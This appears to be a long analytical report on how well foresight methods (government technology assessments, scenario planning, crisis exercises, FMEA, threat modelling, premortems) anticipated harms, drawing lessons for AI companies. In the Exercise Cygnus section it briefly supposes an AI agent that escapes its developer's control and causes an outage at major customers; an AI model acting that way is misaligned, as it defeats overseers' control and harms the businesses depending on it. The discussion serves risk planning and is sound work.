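Whether the Office predicted the harm caused by Robodebt depends on how strictly the prediction is scored. The scheme, which began in 2015, spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. This made people with irregular earnings appear to have been overpaid. The Office had warned of something close to this, that a system might handle "normal" applications quickly and give everyone else delay and error. But a strict scorer might reasonably reject the match, because the Office was thinking mainly of people who applied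 for benefits, not people who received false debts years later.

Lewis (2005), then a student at MIT, found the report's concerns "amazingly accurate" but was disturbed that the Office had treated computer crime and the information gap as secondary. Lewis also thought the Office had failed to see that ordinary people would use their own computers to work with government data. This second criticism is somewhat unfair, because the Office did expect homes to have powerful small computers connected to large databases. It also expected most computers to be on a network by the end of the 1980s, though for home computers this happened later.

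The summary of the 1981 report has a larger gap, however. It does not discuss people harassing each other online, false stories spreading through networks or compulsive use. The Office had defined its subject as systems that organisations run to collect and share information about people and institutions. Under that definition, ordinary people are mostly the subjects of records or the customers of a service, so the Office could easily have overlooked what they might do to one another. An AI company that sets out to study "misuse of our model" could leave out harm from ordinary use in the same way.

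The Office did list "cultural impacts" and "social-political effects" among the long-term issues, but these are too vague to count as predictions.

The verdict on a prediction can also change with time. In 2005, Lewis considered the Office's concern about data crossing national borders "relatively moot" because of the web, and an auditor that year would have counted it as a false alarm. The European Union's highest court then struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States in 2015 and its replacement in 2020, by which time an auditor would have counted the concern as correct.

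*Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1986) examined how federal agencies were using personal data. It concluded that new technology had already eroded the protections of the Privacy Act of 1974. Agencies were profiling people by computer in ways the act did not explicitly cover. The report also warned that people would find it nearly impossible to learn that someone had misused their records, let alone get redress.

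This described an existing problem more than it forecast a future one, much like the monitoring that Collingridge's followers recommend. It still gave Congress time to act, because agencies and companies collected far more data in the following decades.

*Critical Connections*, the Office of Technology Assessment's 1990 report on communications, warned that businesses' use of stored data to target customers could overload people with information and threaten their privacy. It also predicted that new technologies would create new "gatekeepers" of political debate. Social media companies later fitted both descriptions, although "gatekeepers" is vague enough to fit many other organisations.

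The Office reported hopes that targeted messages could help citizens find others who thought like them and form new interest groups. Citizens did so, but extremist groups used the same ability to find recruits, a harm that is easy to miss in advance. The Office also worried that small companies would fall behind because they couldn't afford private communication networks. This concern proved largely unfounded because the public internet later gave them much of what they needed at a low price.

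### How much credit belongs to the method

The Office clearly anticipated some real harms, but its procedure may not have been the reason. Congress was already worried about privacy. It had passed the Privacy Act seven years before the 1981 report, and several of the committees that asked for the work had mentioned privacy or civil liberties. The Office's advisory panel included Pool, Alan Westin, a legal scholar who published a major book on privacy in 1967, and Sherry Turkle, who studied how people relate to computers. Staff wrote an initial list of issues and then revised it using the committees' requests, the panel's advice and related studies.

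The Office probably did more to gather existing worries than to discover new ones. Putting dozens of them into one document had some value, because a worry that only a few scholars share is unlikely to reach a legislator or an engineer. But someone who had read Westin could have named several of the harms in the table without an assessment. Neither the Office nor the auditors of impact statements had a comparison group to show whether the procedure helped.

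The procedure was also slow. According to Blair, an assessment usually took 18 to 24 months and had a direct cost of about $500,000. At the pace METR has measured, the time horizons of AI models would double five to seven times in that period. An AI company would need a much quicker version, perhaps with a smaller panel and fewer reviewers. The Office's successes are only weak evidence that such a version would work.

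They are also imperfect evidence against Collingridge. The Office warned about automated benefit decisions more than thirty years before Robodebt. That left ample time to act, although early warnings about asbestos and lead did not ensure prompt action. But by 1981 American organisations had used computers for about a quarter of a century, and the Office's staff could study existing databases, credit networks and government records. They were extending known problems to larger systems. Developers can do the same for AI harms that have already appeared on a small scale, but the Office's record gives them less reason for confidence about harms without such precedent.

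## What scenario planning and crisis exercises caught and missed

The Office of Technology Assessment wrote for legislators who were free to ignore it. Scenario planners and people who run crisis exercises usually work for the organisation that would have to act, so their record better indicates what an AI company could expect from its own foresight work.

### Shell and the oil crisis of 1973

In October 1973 Arab oil producers imposed an embargo on countries that supported Israel, and oil prices roughly quadrupled. In a booklet about its scenarios, Shell (2013) said its decision makers were mentally prepared because they had already imagined such a crisis. In a profile of Pierre Wack, who led the scenario team, the business magazine strategy+business credits scenario planning with alerting Shell's directors to that crisis, the 1979 price shock, the 1986 oil market collapse and the fall of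 the Soviet Union.

*Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (Wack, 1985) gives a more modest account. Shell had been planning with a system that forecast six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. In 1971 Wack's team presented four scenarios, including one with low economic growth and one in which coal and nuclear power replaced some oil. Top managers found nothing in them that they could act on.

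The team then worked out what each oil-producing country would want. Iran's reserves would probably start to shrink after about five years, which would give it a reason to raise prices instead of output. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it would gain by leaving oil in the ground. In September 1972 the team presented one family of scenarios with a supply disruption and another without. It called one of the calmer scenarios "three miracles" because it required huge discoveries in every oil region at once, producers happy to deplete their reserves to suit their customers, and no wars or accidents. An AI developer could similarly list everything that would have to go right for a planned release to do no serious harm.

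Wack's team was right about the direction of events but not about their date or size. It had placed the disruption in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, reports that the highest oil price in Shell's January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. A year later the Gulf producers' benchmark price was $11.65. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in 1974, recalls having privately guessed $10 to $12. That guess would have been closer than the scenarios, but his recollection appeared in print half a century later.

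Wack himself estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios some months after seeing them. He considered the 1973 version more effective because it spelled out what the crisis would mean for each manager's part of the business. Refiners, for example, learned that refining was about to become a low-growth industry. But that version had little time to work before the embargo convinced the remaining doubters.

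One of the clearest cases of scenario work influencing an investment turned out badly. Jefferson links the early scenario work on coal and nuclear power to Shell's costly purchase in 1973 of half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a design for a gas-cooled reactor. Shell gave up its share in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices.

Historians disagree about how much the scenarios changed Shell. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, questions whether they led directly to better strategy or higher profits, and cites three former Shell planners, including Jefferson, against the "urban legend" that scenarios let Shell anticipate the crises of 1973 and 1979. Fosbrook also notes that insiders organised and financed the only public archive of the scenario work. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*,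 drew on Wack's papers and British government records and found that the forecasts did influence Shell. But other oil companies were also warning governments of shortages, so scenario planning was evidently not the only way to foresee the crisis.

Two former planners wrote in Harvard Business Review (2013) that Shell's method has "never really been about predicting the future". They value it for breaking the habit of assuming that the future will look much like the present, and Shell's managers probably did benefit in this way. The method deserves credit for a well-reasoned warning roughly a year before the 1973 crisis, though most of the company had not yet acted on it when the crisis came.

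### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

Emergency planners had feared for years that a slow, powerful hurricane would flood New Orleans and that the levees would trap the water in low-lying districts. In July 2004 more than 300 participants, mostly federal, state and local officials, spent eight days working through an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. Hurricane Katrina struck 13 months later. A US Senate committee concluded in *Hurricane Katrina* (2006) that the scenario had foreshadowed most of the real storm's impacts.

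Pam's designers predicted flooding throughout the city, hospital generators that would fail before patients could leave, and 200,000 to 300,000 people in need of evacuation after the storm. They were broadly right about the kinds of harm but, as with environmental impact statements, less accurate about their size. They predicted 67,000 deaths, whereas Katrina killed between about 1,400 and 1,800 people, depending on the count. A 2001 planning document had mentioned a possible 5,000 deaths in the city, which was much closer.

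Earlier studies had already described most of the danger, and the exercise was mainly meant to produce a plan. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the committee's report, describes how the planning went wrong. Louisiana asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for money in August 2000 and got no response. When funds arrived in 2004, the planners had only about six weeks to prepare, so they ran the exercise first and wrote the plan from it, reversing the usual order. FEMA thought the proposal too expensive, and the state cut six of its 14 topics, including evacuation before the storm. Cutting evacuation seemed reasonable at the time because other studies had covered it and the state believed it had it under control.

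A 2002 study found that about 100,000 people in the area had no transport. At a follow-up workshop in July 2005, participants worked out that agencies should have 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in position 50 hours before a hurricane arrived, and reported that transport planning was less than 10 per cent complete. The city had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers, and no level of government made the arrangements. FEMA received a draft transport plan two days before Katrina reached land. FEMA had postponed an earlier workshop because it couldn't find $15,000 for travel.

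The unfinished plan still helped. Rescuers used an approach from the exercise: boats and helicopters would take people to the nearest high ground, and other teams would then move them to temporary medical centres. The rescues saved thousands of people, but many then waited for days on dry ground without food or water because there was no transport to take them further.

The House select committee that investigated the response to Hurricane Katrina called it "primarily a failure of initiative", in contrast to the failure of imagination that the 9/11 Commission had found before the 2001 attacks. By the summer of 2005, a contract with 1,200 drivers could have helped New Orleans a great deal, and imagining the disaster more fully would have helped little.

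### Exercise Cygnus and the wrong pandemic

In October 2016 more than 950 people from the British government, the health service, local bodies and six prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a flu pandemic. The organisers set it in the pandemic's seventh week and assumed the disease would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and resources were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. One lesson was that social care would need support if hospitals moved patients into care homes to free beds.

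A coronavirus caused the 2020 pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Exercise Cygnus started in week seven of its simulated pandemic, so participants never practised stopping the virus at the outset. No British exercise before Covid-19 had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns.

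Yet officials had rehearsed for a coronavirus. In February 2016 Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease that had spread in South Korea the year before. The simulated outbreak grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases, with about 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed using hotels for quarantine and agreed on 12 actions, including a plan for expanding test capacity, a briefing on South Korea's response and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anyone and completed neither the briefing nor the work on quarantine.

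Exercise Alice simulated a small outbreak of a virus closely related to the COVID-19 virus, and Exercise Cygnus simulated a national emergency caused by a different virus. According to Hallett, nobody at the department or at Public Health England considered the two together and asked how Britain might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. An AI company could make the same mistake if it held one exercise about an agent that escapes its control and another about a long outage at its biggest customers, but never considered an escaped agent that causes such an outage.

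Flu was a reasonable subject for an exercise, and many of the lessons also applied to Covid-19, since a shortage of hospital capacity matters in any severe pandemic. The mistake was to treat flu as representative of all pandemics. Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and focused on flu, and the government virtually abandoned it when it first faced Covid-19.

Much of the follow-up to Cygnus also stalled. In February 2017 a committee of ministers agreed to consider encouraging non-essential workers to stay at home, planning for pandemics with different characteristics, and more radical ways to control transmission. None of these ideas appeared in the work plan of the board that was supposed to improve readiness. The committee never met again, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018. The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans* describes a programme that was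 two years behind schedule by 2019, and that fell further behind as officials prepared for a no-deal Brexit. In Scotland, eight of the 22 recommendations were incomplete when Covid-19 struck, according to The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?*

Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that hearing about Cygnus and the board had reassured him, even though the exercise had found Britain unprepared.

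South Korea did much better than Britain in early 2020. After its MERS outbreak, it had built up spare isolation beds and a network of laboratories that could expand testing quickly. This fits Collingridge's view that people learn mainly from harms they have lived through. But Britain had also been warned by an exercise in June 2003, held after its first case of SARS, another coronavirus disease. The exercise showed that contact tracing, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and care homes needed attention. Britain had only one confirmed SARS case, whereas South Korea's MERS outbreak put about 17,000 people in quarantine. People may learn much the same lesson from an exercise as from real harm, but be far more willing to pay for the remedy after real harm.

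### Thirty years of imaginary cyberattacks

An organisation can also rehearse repeatedly for a disaster that doesn't happen. American officials, researchers and companies have been imagining a catastrophic cyberattack since the early 1990s. Lawson traces the format of these scenarios partly to the research organisation RAND, which took the name of a planning method from *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. In one RAND scenario, published in 1996, Iran responded to a crisis in the Middle East with devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. In October 2026, with the United States at war with Iran, Lawson judged that cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

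Lawson regards the whole tradition as a failed script, in which catastrophe is always inevitable and only fear or disaster will move Congress to act. But the exercises may have improved defences, and Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise, gives this some support. A team from the National Security Agency broke into Pentagon computers with publicly available tools, and the Defense Department set up a task force to protect its networks the next year, though a real intrusion in early 1998 also influenced that decision. The team attacked the power grid only on paper. The most persuasive part of the exercise was its attack on live systems, which was in effect red teaming.

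If better defences explain why no catastrophe has happened, we would expect poorly defended targets to have suffered one. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours. In 2017 the NotPetya malware cost companies around the world billions of dollars. Neither attack came close to the national collapse in the worst scenarios. This suggests that such a collapse is harder to cause than the writers assumed, or that those who could cause it have had little reason to try. The exercises may still have reduced the losses from these attacks. The attacks are also weak evidence about what attackers could do with a model like OpenAI's Astra.

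Most of these scenarios had no deadline, so nobody can say for certain which were false alarms. AI companies now run their own "day after" exercises. They expect a major attack within 6 to 12 months of October 2026, which is specific enough to check.

### When the sponsor needs a particular result

Lawson also objects to the purpose of many exercises. A company can use them as marketing, to tell a story that it wants members of Congress to hear. Lawson accepts that contingency planning is important and that political scientists have been making war games more systematic, but worries about who chooses the story.

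Shell's scenarios show that a warning can be sound even when the company giving it has an interest in how governments respond. Turnbull argues that Shell used its crisis scenario to influence the British government's energy policy. The company promoted energy conservation partly to discourage governments from nationalising more oil or interfering in its operations.

A sponsor can also protect a favoured plan by controlling the exercise. In 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge, a war game costing about $250 million, to try out new ways of fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who commanded the enemy side, sank 16 American warships in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what Van Riper could do, and the American side won. They had a practical reason to continue, because thousands of troops still needed to train. But the victory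 was not evidence that the new methods worked. An AI company has a similar conflict of interest if the same team writes the scenario, plays the attacker and marks the response.

The failures in these cases call for different precautions:

| Failure | Example | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario is wrong | Iran's devastating cyberattacks | Ask outsiders what would have to be true for it to happen |
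| One scenario becomes the plan | Britain's flu strategy | Change one feature, such as how the disease spreads, and check whether the plan still works |
| Nobody implements the right finding | The buses for New Orleans | Give each action an owner, a budget and a deadline |
| The sponsor cannot lose | Millennium Challenge | Let someone independent control the events and publish the result |

Better scenario writing would help with the problems in the first two rows of the table but do almost nothing for the others. A company that suspects it fails to act on what its exercises find would gain more from checking what it did with the last exercise's findings than from running a new one.

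### What famous cases can support

These cases can't show how often exercises fail, because they became famous through disasters or good stories. Suppose 100 organisations each run an exercise, and 80 act on the findings. The disaster they rehearsed then strikes one in ten of each group. The eight that acted cope well and attract little attention. The two that didn't cope badly, and each becomes the subject of a public inquiry. Someone who read only the inquiries would conclude that organisations never act on their findings, although 80 per cent do.

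Shell's fame probably creates a bias in the other direction, because companies have little reason to publicise scenarios that missed. Wack also observed that planners at many companies abandoned scenarios after managers failed to see what to do with them. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

The Covid-19 Inquiry offers a slightly fairer sample, because it examined exercises that few people had heard of. One in March 2015 showed that English hospitals would struggle to treat several Ebola patients at once. Health agencies soon created a programme for dangerous infectious diseases, with four new treatment centres for airborne ones. Hallett counts the programme as a notable success in preparing for small outbreaks, though the new centres had only eight beds between them. But two experts on health inequality reviewed material from 12 exercises and found no mention of the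 particular needs of vulnerable people. The sample is still not neutral, because the inquiry selected exercises relevant to a disaster that had already happened.

To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to register exercises before the outcomes were known, record who was supposed to do what by when, and track every exercise, including those that no disaster tested.

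## Whether structured methods find more hazards than unaided judgement

Researchers have rarely tested a hazard-finding method by comparing a group that used it with a group that did not. Most studies compare one method with another, or a team's list of hazards with reported incidents. They show how much a careful team overlooks when using a method, but not how much it would have overlooked without it. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, where staff record many of their mistakes, and most of the hospital evidence concerns failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA).

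### Two teams, one clinic

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) ran two workshops on the same day for a London service that monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each workshop had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, none of whom had used such methods before. Both teams had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks.

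The first team spent two hours on the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator asks what would happen if each step went wrong, for example if nobody obtained the list of patients. The second team spent six hours, including lunch, on a healthcare version of FMEA. The SWIFT team found 61 risks and the FMEA team found 72.

The lists had little in common. Only 17 of the SWIFT risks fully matched a risk on the FMEA list, and another 11 partly matched. Of the FMEA risks, 16 had a full match on the SWIFT list and 14 had a partial one. The counts differ because one broad risk could match two narrower ones. The teams also disagreed about the worst dangers. The FMEA team picked out 12 risks that had its highest rating and needed further analysis. None of them had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all.

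A structured method is supposed to make the results depend less on who takes part. The methods and the people both differed in this study, so it can't show which of them caused the disagreement. But the method is unlikely to explain all of it. Two teams from one English hospital trust both used FMEA on the same two antibiotics. Each team listed 50 possible failures, and only 17 appeared on both lists.

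### Estimating what both teams missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. If a third of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about a third of all the fish. The same reasoning, called capture-recapture, works for two lists of hazards:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

N is the estimated total number of hazards, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of hazards on both. For the clinic, n₁ is 61 and n₂ is 72, but m depends on how strictly one defines a match. The table uses the average of the matches counted in each direction.

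| Rule for partial matches | m | Estimated total | Missed by both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 16.5 | 266 | 150 |
| Count each as half | 22.75 | 193 | 83 |
| Count each as a full match | 29 | 151 | 47 |

These figures are a new calculation from the published counts. Potts and colleagues reported a single estimate of 190 hazards, using the middle rule and a version of the formula adjusted for small samples. The new calculation gives a similar total under the middle rule, about 193, of which the teams together found about 110 and missed about 83.

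The formula assumes that both teams drew on the same fixed set of real hazards, that all the hazards were equally easy to find, and that whether one team found a hazard did not affect whether the other did. These assumptions are doubtful. Obvious hazards tend to appear on both lists, which makes the teams look more thorough than they were and the estimated total too low. The teams also shared a diagram and facilitators, which probably had the same effect. But the estimate would be too high if the two methods directed attention to different kinds of hazard, or if some of the listed risks could never happen. It is best read as a sign that both teams missed dozens of hazards.

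Some hazards had almost no chance of reaching either list, and the formula can't account for them. Earlier investigations had found that many of the most serious risks arose when patients moved between the clinic and other services, such as their family doctors. The diagram covered only steps under the clinic's control, so both workshops largely missed these risks. The FMEA team asked whether patients understood their treatment, but set the question aside because it didn't fit the procedure. Neither team mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinic takes blood samples.

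### Comparing the lists with real incidents

Hospitals can also check whether the things that went wrong were on the list. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) did this for the two antibiotic teams. Three other studies looked at radiotherapy: *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2015), *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021), and *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024).

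| Study | Failures listed | Incidents compared | Incidents of a listed type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | 50 per team | 22 | 13 (59 per cent) |
| Yang and colleagues | 63 | 33 | 20 (61 per cent) |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 36 | 38 | 25 (66 per cent) |
| Kornek and colleagues | 23 | 133 | 91 (68 per cent) |

The hit rates are similar, but they are not evidence that FMEA was responsible for the hits, because none of the studies had comparable staff list hazards without it. An experienced pharmacist might have named 60 per cent of the incident types from memory.

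Seven of the nine incidents that the antibiotic teams failed to anticipate were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem. The incidents dated from January 2006 to January 2009 and the teams met in 2009, so the teams could have learned about omitted doses by searching the trust's own database.

Gilmore and Rowbottom found a similar gap. Of the 13 incidents their team missed, nine were delays or problems with appointment times, and two were failures to take a required image. They noticed that the team had mostly discussed what people might do wrong, not what they might fail to do or do late. Better prompts could help, such as STPA's questions about actions that don't happen or happen at the wrong time.

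The same study offers some support for the view that one well-informed person could do the job alone. Before the group met, a physicist drafted a list of 34 failures from old risk assessments and personal knowledge. The rest of the seven-person team then helped to remove two and add four, so 32 of the final 36 came from the draft. However, the physicist had a map of the treatment process, and the others might have thought of more failures if they had started without the draft.

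The miss rate also depends on which events it is measured against. Yang and colleagues report that FMEA missed 17 per cent of failures, because they divide the 13 missed events by all 76 failures that either FMEA or the incident reports had identified. FMEA missed 39 per cent of the 33 near misses that actually occurred. Yang and colleagues describe the missed events as less severe than the failures FMEA identified, but the hospital's reporting system had rated three of the 13 as severe or critical, according to an earlier abstract, *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014).

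Kornek and colleagues ran the clearest forward test, because their hospital in Erlangen, Germany, completed its list before collecting 15 months of reports. Their 68 per cent hit rate depends heavily on one listed failure, an error in marking healthy organs on a scan, which accounted for 68 of the 91 matching reports. Of the 23 listed failures, 11 turned up in the reports, and the unmatched reports led analysts to add 16 new ones. The hit rate by kind of failure was therefore 11 out of 27, or 41 per cent, although the analysts inferred some of the 16 as possible contributing causes. The new failures had risk scores about as high as the original ones, so the team had not simply left out trivial problems.

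Staff in Erlangen also filed their reports on a screen that showed the listed failures as buttons, which may have encouraged them to report those failures. Incident reports are an imperfect record anyway. Physicists and radiographers filed all 38 reports that Gilmore and Rowbottom studied, and doctors filed none.

Twelve of the 23 failures on the Erlangen list did not appear in any report. These were not necessarily false alarms, because rare failures may take more than 15 months to occur and staff may have missed others that did occur. This is one reason the studies provide much more evidence about hit rates than about false alarms.

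### Methods from engineering and computer security

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared three safety analysis methods in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They asked three groups of seven students to write safety requirements for the software in train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used a different method for each system. On average, STPA produced 44 per cent of the requirements, FMEA 33 per cent and fault trees 23 per cent.

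Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call these figures recall, which normally means the share of real items that a method finds. But the three figures add up to 100 per cent, so they seem to show each method's share of the combined output. Nobody knows how many requirements all three methods missed. STPA took longer on average, at 116 minutes compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees. The study had no group working without a method for comparison.

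Threat modelling has a similar problem with completeness. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen studied 57 master's students who used STRIDE to analyse an online newspaper system. STRIDE has checklists for six kinds of threat, such as impersonating a user or disclosing private data. Security experts decided which threats in the STRIDE catalogue applied to the system.

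Teams found an average of 36 per cent of the applicable threats in the first two years of the study, and 31 per cent in the third year, when the system was more complex. Only about a fifth to a quarter of the threats they reported were incorrect. The participants were students, and professionals might do better. But the experts counted only threats that were already in the catalogue, so a team could have scored 100 per cent and still missed a new kind of attack.

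Teams that used the same method got very different results. One correctly identified 53 threats and missed two, while another identified eight and missed 52. Teams that spent more hours did not reliably identify more threats correctly. Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that students didn't realise how much they had missed.

A structured method may even add to this overconfidence. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, after removing several of its main branches. People greatly underestimated how much was missing. Someone can miss gaps in a tidy diagram that they would have noticed in a rough list.

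A longer list of threats isn't always better. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compared a team using STRIDE with one using a variant designed to concentrate on fewer threats. The STRIDE team documented 27 threats, but assessors accepted only 12 because the other 15 descriptions lacked enough detail to show how an attack would work. The second team documented 13 threats, and the assessors accepted all of them.

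### Ranking the hazards

A company that finds 100 hazards can't deal with all of them at once, so it has to decide which matter most. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. It then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

Multiplying these scores is a problem because they are ordinal, which means they give an order but not a distance. Multiplication treats a severity of 8 as exactly twice as bad as a severity of 4, when the scores show only that it is worse. As Shebl and colleagues explain, a failure with scores of 3, 8 and 8 gets the same product, 192, as one with scores of 8, 3 and 8, although the first is minor and frequent and the second is serious and rare. Raising severity by one point then adds 64 to the minor failure's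 product but only 24 to the serious failure's.

In the radiotherapy study by Gilmore and Rowbottom, the team gave "wrong patient" the maximum severity score of 10, but scored it 2 for occurrence because it is rare and 2 for detection because staff check patients' identities. Multiplying the three scores gives 40, which ranked it 31st out of 36. Positioning a patient less than 5 millimetres off target scored 4 for severity, 9 for occurrence and 7 for detection, and the product of 252 ranked it fourth.

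That order depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. If the hospital had labelled the top step of the severity scale 100 instead of 10 and left the other labels alone, the steps would still be in the same order, which is all an ordinal scale records. But "wrong patient" would score 400 and rank above the positioning error.

Gilmore and Rowbottom suggest writing the scores side by side instead of multiplying them. They subtract one from each score, so "wrong patient" becomes 911, and sort the codes from highest to lowest. Only four of the top ten failures under this system were also in the top ten when the scores were multiplied. The new system keeps catastrophic failures near the top of the list, but it ranks every failure with a severity of 10 above every failure with a severity of 9, regardless of how often each occurs. Where data exist, estimating actual frequencies and losses, as in an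 event tree, is better.

However, a better formula can't make inconsistent scores reliable. For half of the 34 failures on the physicist's draft, team members' scores differed by more than five points on at least one of the three scales. Some members had probably imagined a small version of the error and others a large one. The antibiotic teams expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while the people who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. Underreporting may account for some of that difference, but the scores would still be a weak basis for deciding where to spend a safety budget.

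### Why good stories distort probabilities

Vivid detail can make a scenario seem more likely, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference, many of whom used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland.

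An invasion and a suspension of relations together can't be more likely than a suspension, because every future that contains both also contains a suspension. Yet the average estimate was 0.47 per cent for the combined event and 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone, an error called the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, so the longer story felt more plausible.

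Readers can easily make the same mistake with a long AI scenario. If it has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has only about a 33 per cent chance of happening. A reader who finds every step convincing may think it is much more likely. One precaution is to ask readers to estimate the probability of the final harm before and after they read the scenario, then discuss any change.

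Philip Tetlock, who scored political experts' forecasts for two decades, found a related problem with sets of scenarios. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking experts to imagine different futures, such as ways Canada might break up or hold together. As they filled in the details, they raised their estimates for several incompatible futures, until the probabilities added up to more than 100 per cent. Experts who thought more flexibly, and who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this, perhaps because they could see how almost anything might happen.

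Suppose a company fills in a two-by-two scenario matrix and its staff give the four futures probabilities of 40, 35, 30 and 25 per cent, which add up to 130 per cent. Dividing each figure by 1.3 brings the total to 100, but if one future was much more vivid than the others, its share will still be too large.

In *Mental Simulation*, a review of research on imagining the past and the future, Markman and Dyczewski write that imagining the future helps people identify obstacles and prepare for them, but can bias their predictions of how likely events are. They add that there are techniques for reducing such biases. This trade-off supports the proposal from Carpenter and colleagues to separate scenario writers from underwriters.

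### Does a premortem find more risks?

Advocates of the premortem often quote a gain of 30 per cent. Klein (2007) wrote in *Performing a Project Premortem* that a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

In the original study by Mitchell and her colleagues, people who treated an outcome as certain produced about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who treated it as only possible, according to *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so their results do not support the claim that people "correctly" identified more of them. As with the 27 security threats, some of the extra reasons may have been useless.

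Later experiments mostly measured confidence. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 university students each use one of five methods to evaluate a flu lockdown plan. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. After the students had also suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found that imagining failure lowered students' confidence in a cybersecurity plan more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task.

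Because people tend to be overconfident about their plans, lower confidence is often an improvement. But these studies did not establish how likely the plans were to succeed, so they can't show whether the lower confidence was more accurate. A method that made people doubt every plan, good or bad, would also have lowered their confidence.

An experiment published in 2016 by Gallop, Bischoff and a colleague comes closest to comparing a structured method with ordinary discussion. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo, using either a premortem or brainstorming. A panel scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced them.

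*The premortem* reports that the premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both measures, and suggested better changes to the plan. Because the scenario was based on a real project, the panel could also check whether teams found serious problems that the original planners had missed, and the premortem teams found more of these. This is much better evidence than the 30 per cent figure, because it concerns the quality of the risks and uses a case with a known outcome. However, it is one technical case with roughly 20 teams, and the brainstorming teams had also received training, so they were not entirely unaided.

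Evidence from practice is more favourable but less rigorous. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site and recommended the technique. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023), ten teams gave an average of 17.8 reasons why their projects might fail. Complexity was a common worry, but few teams simplified their designs.

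It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from meeting as a group. In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between people who did a premortem alone and people who did one together, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. They also cite a 1991 review that found brainstorming groups produce fewer unique ideas than individuals do. A developer could therefore ask ten people with different jobs to each spend half an hour alone listing ways a product might cause harm, and then merge the lists. This takes about five hours of staff time and needs no facilitator. None of these studies tested whether a full workshop would find more harms.

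## Which harms of AI were foreseen, and by what method

Since 2018, researchers have published several lists of harms that AI might cause, and enough time has passed to check some of them against events. A forecast can be right about the *kind* of harm but wrong about its *date*, its *scale* or its *route* (the steps by which it comes about). Each matters for a different decision. A company can start collecting complaints about romance fraud once it knows that AI will make such fraud easier, but it needs to know the scale to decide how many investigators to hire and the route to build a filter.

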